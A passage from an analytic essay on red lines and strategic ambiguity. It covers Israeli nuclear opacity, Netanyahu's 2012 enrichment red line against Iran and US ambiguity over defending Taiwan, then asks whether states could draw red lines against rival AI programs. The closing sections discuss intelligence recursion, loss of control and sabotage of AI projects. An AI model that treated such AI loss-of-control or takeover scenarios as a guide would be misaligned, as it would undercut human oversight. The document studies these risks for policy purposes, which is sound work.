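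Cohen concedes in *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010) that opacity served Israel well for decades, but he argues that Israel has outgrown it. He says silence keeps Israelis from debating their government's most dangerous weapons and prevents Israel from openly seeking acceptance as a responsible nuclear power. It also shows other countries, including Iran, how to approach the bomb without admitting it. Defenders such as the Israeli strategist Yair Evron answer that a declaration would pressure Arab governments to build their own bombs, embarrass Washington, and add little deterrence, because Israel's neighbours already believe in the arsenal. The defenders have the stronger case on deterrence, which depends on what rivals believe, but Cohen's objection about democracy would hold even if opacity deterred perfectly.

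### Doubt about whether a state is armed

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model the case for hiding a capability mathematically. A large state is deciding whether to attack a small one. The small state starts without advanced weapons and may invest in developing them, though the attempt can fail. It then either admits inspectors, who never make mistakes, or leaves the large state unsure whether it has the weapons.

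The large state may be a dove, which does not want to attack; a hawk, which will attack even an armed opponent; or an opportunist, which attacks only if the small state is likely enough to be unarmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is worth 3 to an opportunist if the small state is unarmed and 8 less if it has advanced weapons. If the opportunist thinks there is an even chance that the small state is armed, the expected value of attacking is 3 − (0.5 × 8) = −1, so its doubt deters it even if the small state has no weapons.

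Doubt about whether a state is armed can also cause mistakes. If attacking an unarmed state is worth 6, the same opportunist expects to gain 6 − 4 = 2 and attacks. If the small state turns out to be armed, the opportunist ends up with 6 − 8 = −2, and both sides would have been better off if inspectors had revealed the weapons.

In the model, a small state that reveals its arsenal to deter an attack may instead provoke one. A few small states are "crazy" and might share their weapons with terrorists, and revealing an arsenal may convince the large state that it is facing one of them.

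The model's main result is that ambiguity can make a small state less likely to build weapons. If inspectors are going to reveal everything, an unarmed state can expect opportunists to attack it, so it has a strong reason to arm. Ambiguity gives it some protection without weapons. When weapons are moderately expensive, this can leave even the large state better off. If they are very expensive, the small state will stay unarmed anyway, and the large state gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small state will probably arm in any case, and opportunists would prefer inspections.

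Baliga and Sjöström mention both Israel and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and Iraq fits their model better. By the late 1990s Saddam no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. Israel had already built its bomb, so ambiguity replaced only testing and announcing it.

The model does not apply directly to a hidden red line. The small state hides a physical fact, which an inspector could verify. An inspector could not verify a trigger, because it is a decision that leaders may not have made yet and can always change. The ambiguity in the model also protects the state that fears an attack, whereas a hidden red line belongs to the state that threatens one. Finally, the large state in the model makes a single choice, whether to attack, so it cannot advance in small steps to find out what the other side will tolerate,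 as a rival testing a hidden line would.

In the model, the large state can send a conciliatory message. Doves send it because they want the small state to stay unarmed, and hawks copy it because they want the same thing. If the small state thinks hawks are common enough relative to doves, it stops believing the message. This part of the model is still relevant because a government that promises to leave a rival alone below a certain limit could face the same suspicion.

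### The line on the diagram

Netanyahu addressed the General Assembly on 27 September 2012. According to his office's text, *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (2012), he described three stages on the way to a bomb: making enough low-enriched uranium, then enough medium-enriched uranium, then enough highly enriched uranium. He said Iran had finished the first stage and would finish the second by the following summer at the latest. It would then be a few months, or even weeks, from having the material for its first bomb. He drew his red line just before the end of the second stage and predicted that Iran would back down. He gave no quantity and did not explicitly threaten to attack, but he called the enrichment plants targets that "we can definitely see and credibly target".

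Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the lighter isotope a bomb depends on. Centrifuges remove the heavier atoms. Four remain for each light atom at 20 percent enrichment, Netanyahu's medium stage, and one remains for every nine light atoms at 90 percent, which is weapons grade. The Belfer Center's *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line?* (2013) estimates that a country that has reached 20 percent has done roughly 90 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade.

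Netanyahu gave practical reasons for drawing the line at enrichment. Enrichment required thousands of centrifuges in large plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly reported on Iran's progress, but Iran could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom. Foreign intelligence agencies had failed for more than two years to notice a huge enrichment plant under a mountain, so he did not want to rely on them to find a small workshop in time.

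Analysts supplied the number he had left out. The Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* says that 240 to 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent would be enough for one bomb if enriched further. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from the same month called the 240-kilogram line unconfirmed and said the true amount might be about 200 kilograms, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. The difference mattered because Iran's stock would soon approach 200 kilograms.

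### How Iran stayed below the limit

Iran kept enriching uranium to 20 percent, but it converted some of the enriched gas into oxide powder, which it said would fuel a medical research reactor in Tehran. Centrifuges use gas, so Iran would have needed time to turn the powder back into gas before enriching it further.

| IAEA report | 20 percent uranium produced since 2010 | Left as gas |
|---|---|---|
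| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg |

Total production had therefore passed 250 kilograms by February 2013, about when Netanyahu's forecast implied it would. But between February and November the stock of gas grew by only 29 kilograms, or about 3 a month. At that pace, Iran would have needed another year and a half to bring the stock to 250 kilograms.

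Even with published figures, Israelis disagreed about whether Iran had crossed the line. In the spring of 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said that it had. Netanyahu insisted that it had not, as reported in The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line*. By then, Iran's total production was over the limit but its stock of gas was under it, so the answer could depend on which was counted. Netanyahu's office had treated even an approach to the line as a grave matter, complaining in February of "rapid progress toward the red line" (*PM Netanyahu's Office Responds to the IAEA Report*, 2013).

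The line seems to have changed what Iran did with its uranium more than how much it produced. The Iran Times observed that Iran was enriching to 20 percent as fast as before but converting more and more of the product, and concluded that Iran had taken the threat seriously. The timing leaves some doubt, because the Carnegie Endowment dates the slowdown in Iran's stockpiling to the second half of 2012, possibly before the speech. But news reports had already described an Israeli red line that year, so Iran could have been responding to it before Netanyahu made it official. Severe sanctions and Iran's use for reactor fuel may also have contributed.

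A writer for the Washington Institute had warned that a public threat would make it humiliating for Iran to comply. Conversion avoided this problem because Iran could stay below the line while claiming that it was only making reactor fuel.

Over the same period Iran installed more centrifuges, including a faster model. More and faster centrifuges can turn the same stock into weapons-grade material sooner, so the threshold in kilograms left less and less time for a response. The limit applied to one stockpile but not to centrifuges, a flaw that Altman and Miller call incompleteness.

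The line did help keep the stock down during negotiations. In November 2013 Iran agreed to an interim deal that gave it six months to dilute all its remaining 20 percent gas or convert it to oxide. Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake", although the Belfer Center argued that by his own measure he should have welcomed it. He objected that Iran kept its centrifuges, which suggests that the line never covered everything he feared.

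### From 20 percent to 60 percent

The full agreement, reached in 2015, capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and Iran's stock at 300 kilograms, and limited the number and type of centrifuges. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, Iran started enriching to 60 percent, which leaves only two heavy uranium atoms for every three light ones.

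The Washington Institute had read the 2012 line as also ruling out any enrichment above 20 percent. By that reading, Iran crossed the line in 2021, but Israel did not bomb its enrichment plants for another four years. The political scientist Graham Allison, quoted in JTA's *Israel’s ever-shifting red lines, and what’s missing from the Iran debate*, had said of earlier Israeli warnings that Israel retreated to a new line each time Iran crossed one, which "undermined Israel's credibility". Sabotage in Iran, much of it widely attributed to Israel, suggests that Israel had not simply accepted the program, but Iran could reasonably conclude that exceeding a particular level of enrichment would not bring an air attack.

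American warnings focused on the finished weapon. President Biden promised in June 2021 that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch", as Brewer and Miller note. By October 2023 Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). Western officials then privately warned Iran about its growing stock of 60 percent uranium and signalled that they were prepared to respond in a more serious but unspecified way. Between January and March 2024, Iran slightly reduced the stock for the first time. The reduction was too small to lengthen the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and Iran may also have been reacting to American air strikes on its allies or trying to avoid censure at an IAEA meeting.

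Iran drew red lines too. After it attacked Israel in April 2024, an officer responsible for protecting its nuclear sites said that Israeli action against them, or even threats, might make Iran reconsider its policy against building nuclear weapons. Other Iranians said the trigger would be any attack on Iranian soil, or a threat to the country's existence. Israel struck air defences near a nuclear site that April. In October it hit missile factories and a building once used for nuclear weapons research, and Iran did not openly build a bomb in response. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that such threats became rarer as the danger of attack grew, probably because officials had come to think that the threats invited an attack.

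Iran instead moved quietly towards a weapon. Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies detected Iranian work on computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives that could help it build a bomb. American officials did not think Iran had decided to build one, but by July the agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a bomb. In *Blocking the Breakout*, Noronha (2024) urged the United States to declare and enforce a red line, and reported that Washington had already warned Iran privately about the work.

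### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders on 13 June 2025, and the United States later bombed the main enrichment plants. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun taking steps to turn it into weapons. Reports that Iranian scientists were exploring a crude device were a key factor in Israel's decision to attack, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*. In 2012, Netanyahu had avoided drawing his red line at such work because it was so hard to detect.

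The public demands made before the attack did not clearly identify this trigger. Trump had given Iran sixty days to reach a new agreement, and Israel struck on the sixty-first. Netanyahu wanted Iran to dismantle its entire enrichment program. Iran was already defying that demand, so the demand did not show which further step would bring an attack. The private American warning reported by Noronha was closer to the actual trigger, but Israel was the first to strike.

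The bombing badly damaged the program but left Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent buried in deep tunnels. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of this uranium when the attack began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and by the end of 2025 inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants, so they could not check how much uranium remained or where it was.

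A broader campaign against Iran began in 2026. Trump had publicly threatened new strikes if Iran rebuilt its nuclear program, without saying how much rebuilding would trigger them. That January he had also threatened to intervene if the Iranian government killed peaceful protesters. By then, a limit in kilograms would have been almost impossible to apply because no inspectors could measure Iran's uranium stock.

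### Measuring the distance to a weapon

A numerical limit has to measure something closely tied to the danger. Physicists can estimate how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, so the 250-kilogram limit was not arbitrary. There may be no comparable quantity for AI. A limit also needs a rule for what counts toward it, such as whether to include uranium in oxide form. Netanyahu left that rule to others, and his former intelligence chief disagreed with him about whether Iran had reached the limit.

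Someone also has to measure compliance with a stated limit, preferably someone both sides trust. In 2013 Israel and Iran could read the same IAEA reports. Inspectors let the threatening state see violations and let a complying state prove its compliance. Iran lost that means of reassurance when it shut the inspectors out.

Finally, the line must be far enough from the weapon to leave time for a response. Suppose inspectors visit every two weeks, governments need two weeks to confirm a violation and decide what to do, and an attack takes a week to prepare. A line two months from a bomb then leaves about three weeks to spare, while a line one month away is too close. Better centrifuges shorten the time to a bomb, so governments need to limit the centrifuges as well as the uranium, or keep recalculating how much uranium is too much.

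## Taiwan: leaving the response unstated

American presidents have mostly left open whether the United States would fight if China invaded Taiwan. Nobody would dispute that an invasion had happened, whereas Israelis could disagree about whether Iran had crossed a limit measured in kilograms. China would have to gather ships and tens of thousands of troops on its coast, where satellites could detect them, and send them across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

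### What Congress promised

From 1955 a treaty committed the United States to act against an armed attack on Taiwan. President Jimmy Carter ended the treaty when he recognised the government in Beijing as the government of China. Congress replaced part of it with the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979). The act declares that any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be "of grave concern to the United States". It promises Taiwan defensive weapons and makes it American policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. If a danger arises, the president must inform Congress, and together they decide on "appropriate action".

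The United States must therefore be able to defend Taiwan but is not required to do so. Congress stated one part of a red line, the capability to respond, and left open another, the will to respond.

The trigger is clear in the main cases but less clear in marginal ones. China could begin with something milder than an embargo, such as having its coast guard inspect some ships bound for Taiwan and calling this customs enforcement. Congress's definition of "Taiwan" also names only the main island and the Pescadores, although Taiwan governs Kinmen too, which Eisenhower and Dulles knew as Quemoy. An attack there would fall in the kind of grey area where Altman found that most land grabs occur.

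### Restraining two governments at once

ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs Clarity* defines the American policy as a refusal to promise Taipei that the United States would fight or to promise Beijing that it would stay out. The policy is meant to deter Beijing from attacking, since the United States might intervene, and Taipei from declaring formal independence, since American help is not assured. Analysts call this dual deterrence.

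Templeman (2026), in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, argues that China's Communist Party can tolerate Taiwan's self-rule, as it has for 75 years, as long as unification remains possible. He thinks the party would go to war over a declaration of independence that other countries widely recognised, because it would end that possibility.

An example with invented numbers shows what dual deterrence requires. Suppose taking Taiwan is worth 40 to Beijing if the United States stays out, and a war with the United States would leave Beijing 60 worse off. Beijing then attacks only if it puts the chance of American intervention below 40 percent. Suppose also that independence is worth 20 to Taipei if the United States protects it, and that facing China alone would leave Taipei 80 worse off. Taipei then declares independence only if it puts the chance of intervention above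 80 percent. Neither government acts if both put the chance between 40 and 80 percent.

As China's forces grow, a war with the United States may cost Beijing less, and the range narrows.

| Beijing's loss in a war with the United States | Chance of intervention that deters Beijing | Chance that restrains both governments |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 40% | 40% to 80% |
| 20 | Above 67% | 67% to 80% |
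| 5 | Above 89% | None |

In the last row, any chance of American intervention high enough to deter Beijing also emboldens Taipei. One remedy is a conditional promise, under which the United States might be 95 percent likely to fight if China attacked without provocation and 20 percent likely if Taiwan had declared independence first. That would restrain both governments in every row. In *Constructing International Security*, the political scientist Brett Benson examines when a defender should make such a promise and when it should stay vague. The answer depends partly on how well the defender can observe the steps that lead to war. A defender that cannot tell who started a conflict cannot apply the condition, so it may discourage recklessness better by leaving its ally unsure of rescue.

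Another remedy relies on the two governments judging the same uncertainty differently. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a mathematical study of this problem, assumes ambiguity in the economist Daniel Ellsberg's sense, meaning that nobody can put a single figure on the odds. In its model, China is deterred as if the United States would certainly fight, while Taiwan behaves as if it would not. In the example above, both might know only that the chance of the United States fighting is between 30 and 90 percent. A cautious China would plan for 90 and a cautious Taiwan for 30, so both would hold back even in the last row.

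This result depends on both governments assuming the worst. If Beijing optimistically put the chance of American intervention at 30 percent and Taipei put it at 90, each would take the step the policy is meant to prevent. The experiments on shared resources described earlier, in which uncertain people took too much, suggest that this could happen.

Britain tried something similar in July 1914. Benson recounts that its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give France and Russia firm guarantees. Many have since blamed his vagueness for the war. German leaders hoped for British neutrality until late in the crisis, though nobody can know whether an early warning would have stopped them.

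The fear of emboldening an ally may also be exaggerated. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency of people with protection to take more risks. But Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay show in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that this tendency can help keep the peace. An ally that expects support is more willing to fight back, so an aggressor has less reason to start a crisis. A promise to defend Taiwan might therefore make an invasion less attractive to China, while also making a declaration of independence more attractive to Taiwan.

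### Missiles in 1995 and a referendum in 2003

In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, gave a speech at Cornell University after Congress pressed President Clinton to let him come. China saw the visit as a step towards independence and fired missiles into the sea north of Taiwan the next month. That autumn Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defense, what the United States would do in a war over the island. He replied that neither government knew, because the answer would depend on the circumstances. A writer for Small Wars Journal traces the term "strategic ambiguity" to Nye in the mid-1990s and notes that it appears in no American law or formal policy on Taiwan.

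China fired more missiles in March 1996, near Taiwan's main ports, shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. The exercises ended, and Lee won with 54 percent of the vote. The carriers made American intervention more believable without any new promise, and Clinton could withdraw them later without breaking his word. They may not have prevented a war, since China had probably not intended to invade.

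Both governments could claim some success. In a 2000 study, the political scientist Robert Ross argued that the United States had protected its reputation for defending its partners, and that China had made Washington more careful about Taiwan's status. Clinton said publicly in 1998 that the United States did not support independence. China spent the following decades acquiring missiles and submarines that could threaten carriers.

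Events a few years later tested the Taiwanese half of dual deterrence. In April 2001 President George W. Bush said that he would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. This was the firmest statement any president had made in years, although Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Bringing Clarity to “Ambiguity” on Taiwan* (2020) notes that such help could stop short of sending troops. Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, then risked provoking Beijing by declaring in 2002 that there was one country on each side of the strait and planning a referendum in 2003 on China's missiles. That December Bush, with China's premier beside him, publicly criticised Chen for seeming willing to change the status quo on his own.

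The sequence fits the fear that firm American support emboldens Taipei, although Chen was also running for re-election. He softened the referendum's wording but still held the vote, which failed because too few people took part. Uncertainty about whether Washington would come to Taiwan's rescue had not been enough to restrain him. To the extent that Washington did restrain him, it did so by telling him plainly that it disapproved.

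### Biden's answers and Trump's silence

President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan. Asked in October 2021 whether it would come to the island's aid, he answered, "Yes, we have a commitment to do that," according to Chen's *The US has practised ‘strategic ambiguity’ on Taiwan for decades*. He gave similar answers in Tokyo in May 2022 and on American television that September, when he confirmed that he meant sending American troops. Each time, officials said the policy had not changed. No treaty or law contains the commitment he described.

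The corrections could not fully restore the earlier uncertainty. Beijing had good reason to give Biden's words more weight than his press office's, because the president commands the armed forces. But his words could not commit later presidents. Listeners also disagreed about whether he had misspoken. An analyst quoted by Chen thought that the contradictions were deliberate and that American officials were using Taiwan against Beijing. In the September interview, Biden also said that independence was Taiwan's own decision, which weakened the American message to Taipei even as he strengthened the one to Beijing.

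President Trump has gone back to refusing to say whether the United States would defend Taiwan. In November 2025 he told an interviewer that Xi Jinping, China's leader, understood what would happen if he attacked. When they met in Beijing in May 2026, Xi asked him directly whether the United States would defend the island. Trump said he replied, "I don't talk about that," according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It Directly*. He told reporters that only he knew the answer, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said policy was unchanged. Xi's question suggests he did not know the answer, or wanted to find out what Trump might concede.

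Trump and Xi's September meeting in Washington did not resolve the question of Taiwan, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan. According to China's account, Trump also said that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that this is the usual American wording and is weaker than "opposes", the word Beijing has sought. "Opposes" would put the United States on record against independence even if Beijing and Taipei agreed to it peacefully.

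A president can change expectations even by repeating an old formula, if he repeats it to the right audience. A Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) called Trump's statement an important part of the talks. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, judged that China had gained room on Taiwan from the year's three summits. Trump may be keeping his decision secret, may not have made one, or may be saving Taiwan for a bargain over trade. Any of these would explain his silence, but only the first is the policy that dual deterrence describes.

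### The argument for a pledge

Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and his colleague David Sacks reopened the debate in *American Support for Taiwan Must Be Unambiguous* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). They accept that ambiguity once restrained Beijing and Taipei but think it has "run its course". They want the United States to say explicitly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan, while still recognising only one Chinese government.

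They start from the claim that ambiguity was easy when China was weak. Sacks told an interviewer in February 2026 that deterrence had worked "almost by default", because China lacked the forces to take the island (Pak 2026, *David Sacks Interview*). American intelligence agencies believe that Xi has told his armed forces to be ready by 2027. This is a move down the table above, and few people dispute it. Jennifer Kavanagh, in Brookings' *Cross-Strait Crossroads* (2026), accepts it too but draws the opposite conclusion. She wants Washington to announce that it will not send forces, because a war could kill tens or hundreds of thousands on each side and might turn nuclear, and because she does not consider Taiwan a vital American interest.

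Haass and Sacks also assume that Beijing doubts American will and that a statement would reduce the doubt. Turpin (2026) agrees, arguing in *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* that authoritarian governments tend to think democracies are unwilling to fight and that ambiguity feeds this belief. Others reply that Chinese planners already expect the United States to intervene. In the example, Beijing is deterred if it sees at least a 67 percent chance of American intervention. A pledge that raised its estimate from 60 to 70 percent could prevent a war, but one that raised it from 80 to 90 would change nothing. Which argument is right depends on Xi's own estimate, which outsiders do not know.

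The United States must also be able to keep its pledge. The Diplomat's *‘Strategic Clarity’ Won’t Solve the United States’ Taiwan Dilemma* (2020) objects that an open commitment means little without sure military capacity. Sacks and Turpin both want stronger forces along with clearer words, but Sacks told Pak that the war against Iran had used up many of the missiles and interceptors that a defence of Taiwan would need. Snyder and Borghard's review of past crises suggests that a promise will not create resolve, and it cannot replace missing weapons either. A firm pledge might even make a war worse, because if China were certain that the United States would intervene, it would have more reason to open its attack by bombing American bases in Japan and Guam.

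The next dispute is over whether the pledge itself would provoke Beijing. Haass (2021) distinguishes a war of choice, which China might start because it expected to win with little loss, from a war of necessity, which it would feel bound to fight if Taiwan declared independence. He wants to deter the first without causing the second. Templeman thinks a formal guarantee meant to deter the first would probably cause the second, because Beijing would see it as permanently closing the path to unification. Sacks answers that the pledge would not be a "blank check", because it would be conditional on Taiwan keeping the status quo. Much would depend on the pledge's form. A sentence in a speech would alarm Beijing less than a treaty with American troops on the island, but the next president could withdraw it more easily.

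Finally, Haass and Sacks think a pledge would not make Taiwan reckless. Sacks argues that Taiwan's voters know China would attack if the island declared independence, even if Washington had promised to defend it. Even a successful defence would devastate the island. In the example, that damage turns Taipei's gain of 20 into a loss, so Taipei would not declare independence whatever it was promised.

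Opinion surveys mostly support him. Templeman reports that 20 to 30 percent of Taiwanese want independence now or eventually, but about 70 percent would support it if it did not lead to war. Fear of war, and mainly of China, therefore restrains many people. He also finds that Taiwanese who expect American help are far more willing to accept higher defence spending or longer conscription than those who do not. This is evidence against the worry, raised in the Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*, that only ambiguity makes Taiwan invest in its own defence.

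But people who trust the United States may differ from those who don't in other ways, so these surveys cannot show the effect of a pledge. To measure it, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that Washington had promised to fight, then compare their answers with the other half's. Even that would measure only voters' opinions, and a president such as Chen can act before his voters agree.

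Of the four premises, the claim about Taiwan's caution has the best support. The claim about Chinese doubts is the weakest, and it matters most, because a pledge is worth its risks only if Beijing underestimates American will. Benson (2022), in *Why it makes sense for the U.S. to not commit*, favors ambiguity. Brookings' *Should the United States change its policies toward Taiwan* proposes a middle course, in which the United States would tell Beijing plainly that an attack would end their trading relationship, without saying whether it would go to war.

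### China's loosely worded triggers

Beijing has its own red line. In March 2005, after Chen's re-election, China's legislature passed the Anti-Secession Law with no votes against it. Under Article 8, the state "shall" use "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession "under any name or by any means", if "major incidents" occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted".

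China has therefore declared its will and its triggers, but in words that let it decide when a trigger has occurred. The law does not define a major incident or set a deadline for reunification. In a 2000 white paper, Beijing had made a slightly more specific threat, to use force if Taiwan refused indefinitely to negotiate, and did not enforce it. The looser wording has protected Chinese leaders from the commitment trap. When Chen shut down a council devoted to unification in 2006, Beijing condemned him but did not have to explain why it had not attacked.

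The clause on exhausted possibilities is closer to compellence than the other two, which are deterrent because Taiwan complies by not seceding. It implies that Taiwan must eventually move towards unification, but it lacks the deadline that Schelling thought a compellent threat needs.

Americans try to infer Beijing's unstated deadline for unification from Xi's speeches and military plans. Sacks notes that Xi has said the Taiwan question cannot be passed on to future generations, and that he has tied unification to a national revival due by 2049. Templeman sees mostly continuity under Xi. He notes that Chinese military activity near Taiwan increased after the election of a new Taiwanese president in 2016, not after Xi took power in 2012. He also warns that Beijing gains by making unification seem more urgent than it is.

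Beijing likewise has to infer what the United States intends from arms sales, warships and politicians' visits. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, went to Taipei in August 2022, China fired missiles into the waters around the island. Templeman thinks such visits do harm because they suggest support for independence without making Taiwan any safer, whereas weapons and training signal only that change must be peaceful. Persuasion's *When Ambiguity Is No Longer Strategic* criticizes the contradictory messages Beijing now hears from presidents, their staff and Congress. Ambiguity about whether the United States would fight works only if Beijing is fairly sure that the United States is not trying to separate Taiwan from China for good.

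The two vague lines also affect each other. The Heritage Foundation's *Should the USA Maintain Its Policy of Strategic Ambiguity Towards Taiwan* says that a commitment like a defence treaty would probably cross the line in China's Anti-Secession Law. If so, Washington cannot clarify its own response without risking crossing that line, and it cannot know beforehand how much clarification would cross it.

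### What the long peace can prove

China has not tried to invade Taiwan since the United States adopted its present policy in 1979. Defenders of ambiguity often cite this as proof that it works, but it is weak evidence for any years when China was unlikely to attack anyway. Turpin describes the strait in 1982 as an insurmountable moat for Chinese forces. The years since China began to have a plausible chance of success are better evidence, but there are few of them.

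China has had other reasons for restraint during those years. Templeman thinks a war would endanger its trade surplus, which was $1.2 trillion in 2025. Kavanagh notes that China still depends on advanced chips from Taiwan, whose factories would probably not survive the fighting. Taiwan has also never declared independence, so Beijing has not faced the event most likely to make it attack.

Observers disagree about which policy has kept the peace. A writer for the Hudson Institute claims that American clarity about the use of force, not ambiguity, has done so for seventy years. The years of the defence treaty offer a rough comparison. China did not invade Taiwan then either, but in 1958 it shelled Quemoy, which the treaty did not clearly cover. That fits the case for a declared line, since China attacked where the American commitment was uncertain and left Taiwan alone. But Quemoy was within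 range of Chinese artillery and Taiwan was not, which may explain the difference just as well.

The record shows that ambiguity about the response does not quickly lead to war, even between governments that distrust each other and disagree about something both consider important. The record does not establish that ambiguity prevented a war that a pledge would have allowed, or that ambiguity will restrain China if it is able to win.

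### Conditions for applying the policy to AI

A government that copied this policy by leaving its response to a rival's AI program unstated would need a trigger as recognisable as an invasion fleet. Washington can be vague about whether it would fight because Beijing knows which action could lead to war. If the rival could not tell which AI development mattered, it would be uncertain about both the trigger and the response, and the experiments with hidden thresholds suggest that uncertainty about the trigger is the more damaging of the two.

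The policy also depends on having a second party to restrain. Ambiguity weakens the American warning to Beijing, but it is worth accepting largely because it may keep Taipei cautious. A state that threatened a rival's AI program only to protect itself would have no partner to restrain, so ambiguity would weaken its warning without this benefit. The parallel with Taiwan would be closer if the state were protecting an ally's AI projects from sabotage and feared that a firm guarantee would encourage the ally to take risks. Even then, the state would have to be able to tell which side had acted first, as Benson's work on conditional promises implies.

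The Taiwan case also differs from preventive sabotage because the United States threatens to respond to an attack, so Beijing can avoid war by not starting one. A rival facing sabotage has no equally obvious way to stay safe, and leaving the response unstated does not give it one.

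## Which AI developments a red line could name

The debate over sabotaging AI programs has produced at least six proposed triggers: an intelligence recursion, a training run above a certain size, a dangerous skill in hacking or biology, a data centre built to survive attack or escape notice, a national project to monopolise AI, and a large enough concentration of advanced chips.

### Five tests

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must have no way to reach the danger without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. A red line at an attack on Taiwan meets all three conditions, since China cannot seize the island by force without crossing it.

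The historical cases suggest two more tests. The rival must be able to tell how close its program is to the line, or it may cross by mistake. Enough time must also remain after the crossing for the threatening state to notice, decide and act, which is why Netanyahu drew his line at enrichment rather than at the finished bomb.

| Trigger | Must a rival cross it to become dangerous? | Can outsiders see it? | Can a state define it exactly? | Does the developer know where it stands? | Time left after crossing |
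|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Perhaps not | Poorly | Not yet | Roughly | Disputed: days to years |
| Training run above a fixed size | Less surely each year | They see the chips but not their use | Yes | Yes | Weeks to months |
| Cyber or biological skill | No | Mainly in released models | Only with an agreed test | Only after testing | Little |
| Hardened or hidden data centre | No | Construction yes, concealment no | Partly | Yes | Often years |
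| State project for AI monopoly | No | Yes, if it is big | No, it depends on motive | Yes, but it cannot prove its motive | Probably years |
| Concentration of advanced chips | Yes, with present methods | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Months to years |

These entries are judgments, and several could change as the technology does.

### Intelligence recursion

A red line could name a recursion, in which AIs carry out AI research on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A recursion could lead to domination or a loss of control, so a red line here would be close to the outcomes governments fear.

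Full autonomy, where no human is left doing AI research, also stands out as a stopping place, just as "no gas" did for Schelling. The opposite end of the scale, "no AI in AI research," would be an equally simple rule, but companies passed that point years ago.

Analysts disagree about whether a state could act in time to stop a recursion. Hendrycks wrote on X that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. David Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also expects China to have time to notice an American recursion, though he acknowledges that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take it by surprise.

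The disagreement depends on how much research an automated laboratory would need to do to develop a decisive weapon and how much faster than people it would work, neither of which is known. Suppose the research would take people five years. At ten times the speed it would take six months, and at a hundred times, eighteen days. If the state that made the threat needs two months to notice, one to decide and one to prepare an attack, it would have two months to spare at the tenfold speed, but at the hundredfold speed it would still be gathering evidence when the research finished.

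Hendrycks and colleagues point out, however, that even if a superintelligence designed a missile defence, factories would still have to build it. This makes the longer estimates more plausible for weapons that need a lot of hardware, but not for cyberweapons or a loss of control.

MIRI objects that even a recursion lasting months is a bad place for a red line, because a state that waits until a rival has deployed its automated researchers has waited as long as it possibly could. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, the inspections and other openness that MAIM encourages would let states commit to earlier lines. But MIRI had already argued that this reasoning is circular, because a state is supposed to win that openness by threatening sabotage, and to make the threat it needs a line it can already monitor.

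### How automated is AI research now?

The other main objection is that the automation of AI research increases gradually. MIRI expects AI's help to researchers to grow smoothly, which invites salami tactics. Delaney calls recursion a "quite fuzzy and continuous" red line. Internal figures from one leading company now illustrate this gradual increase.

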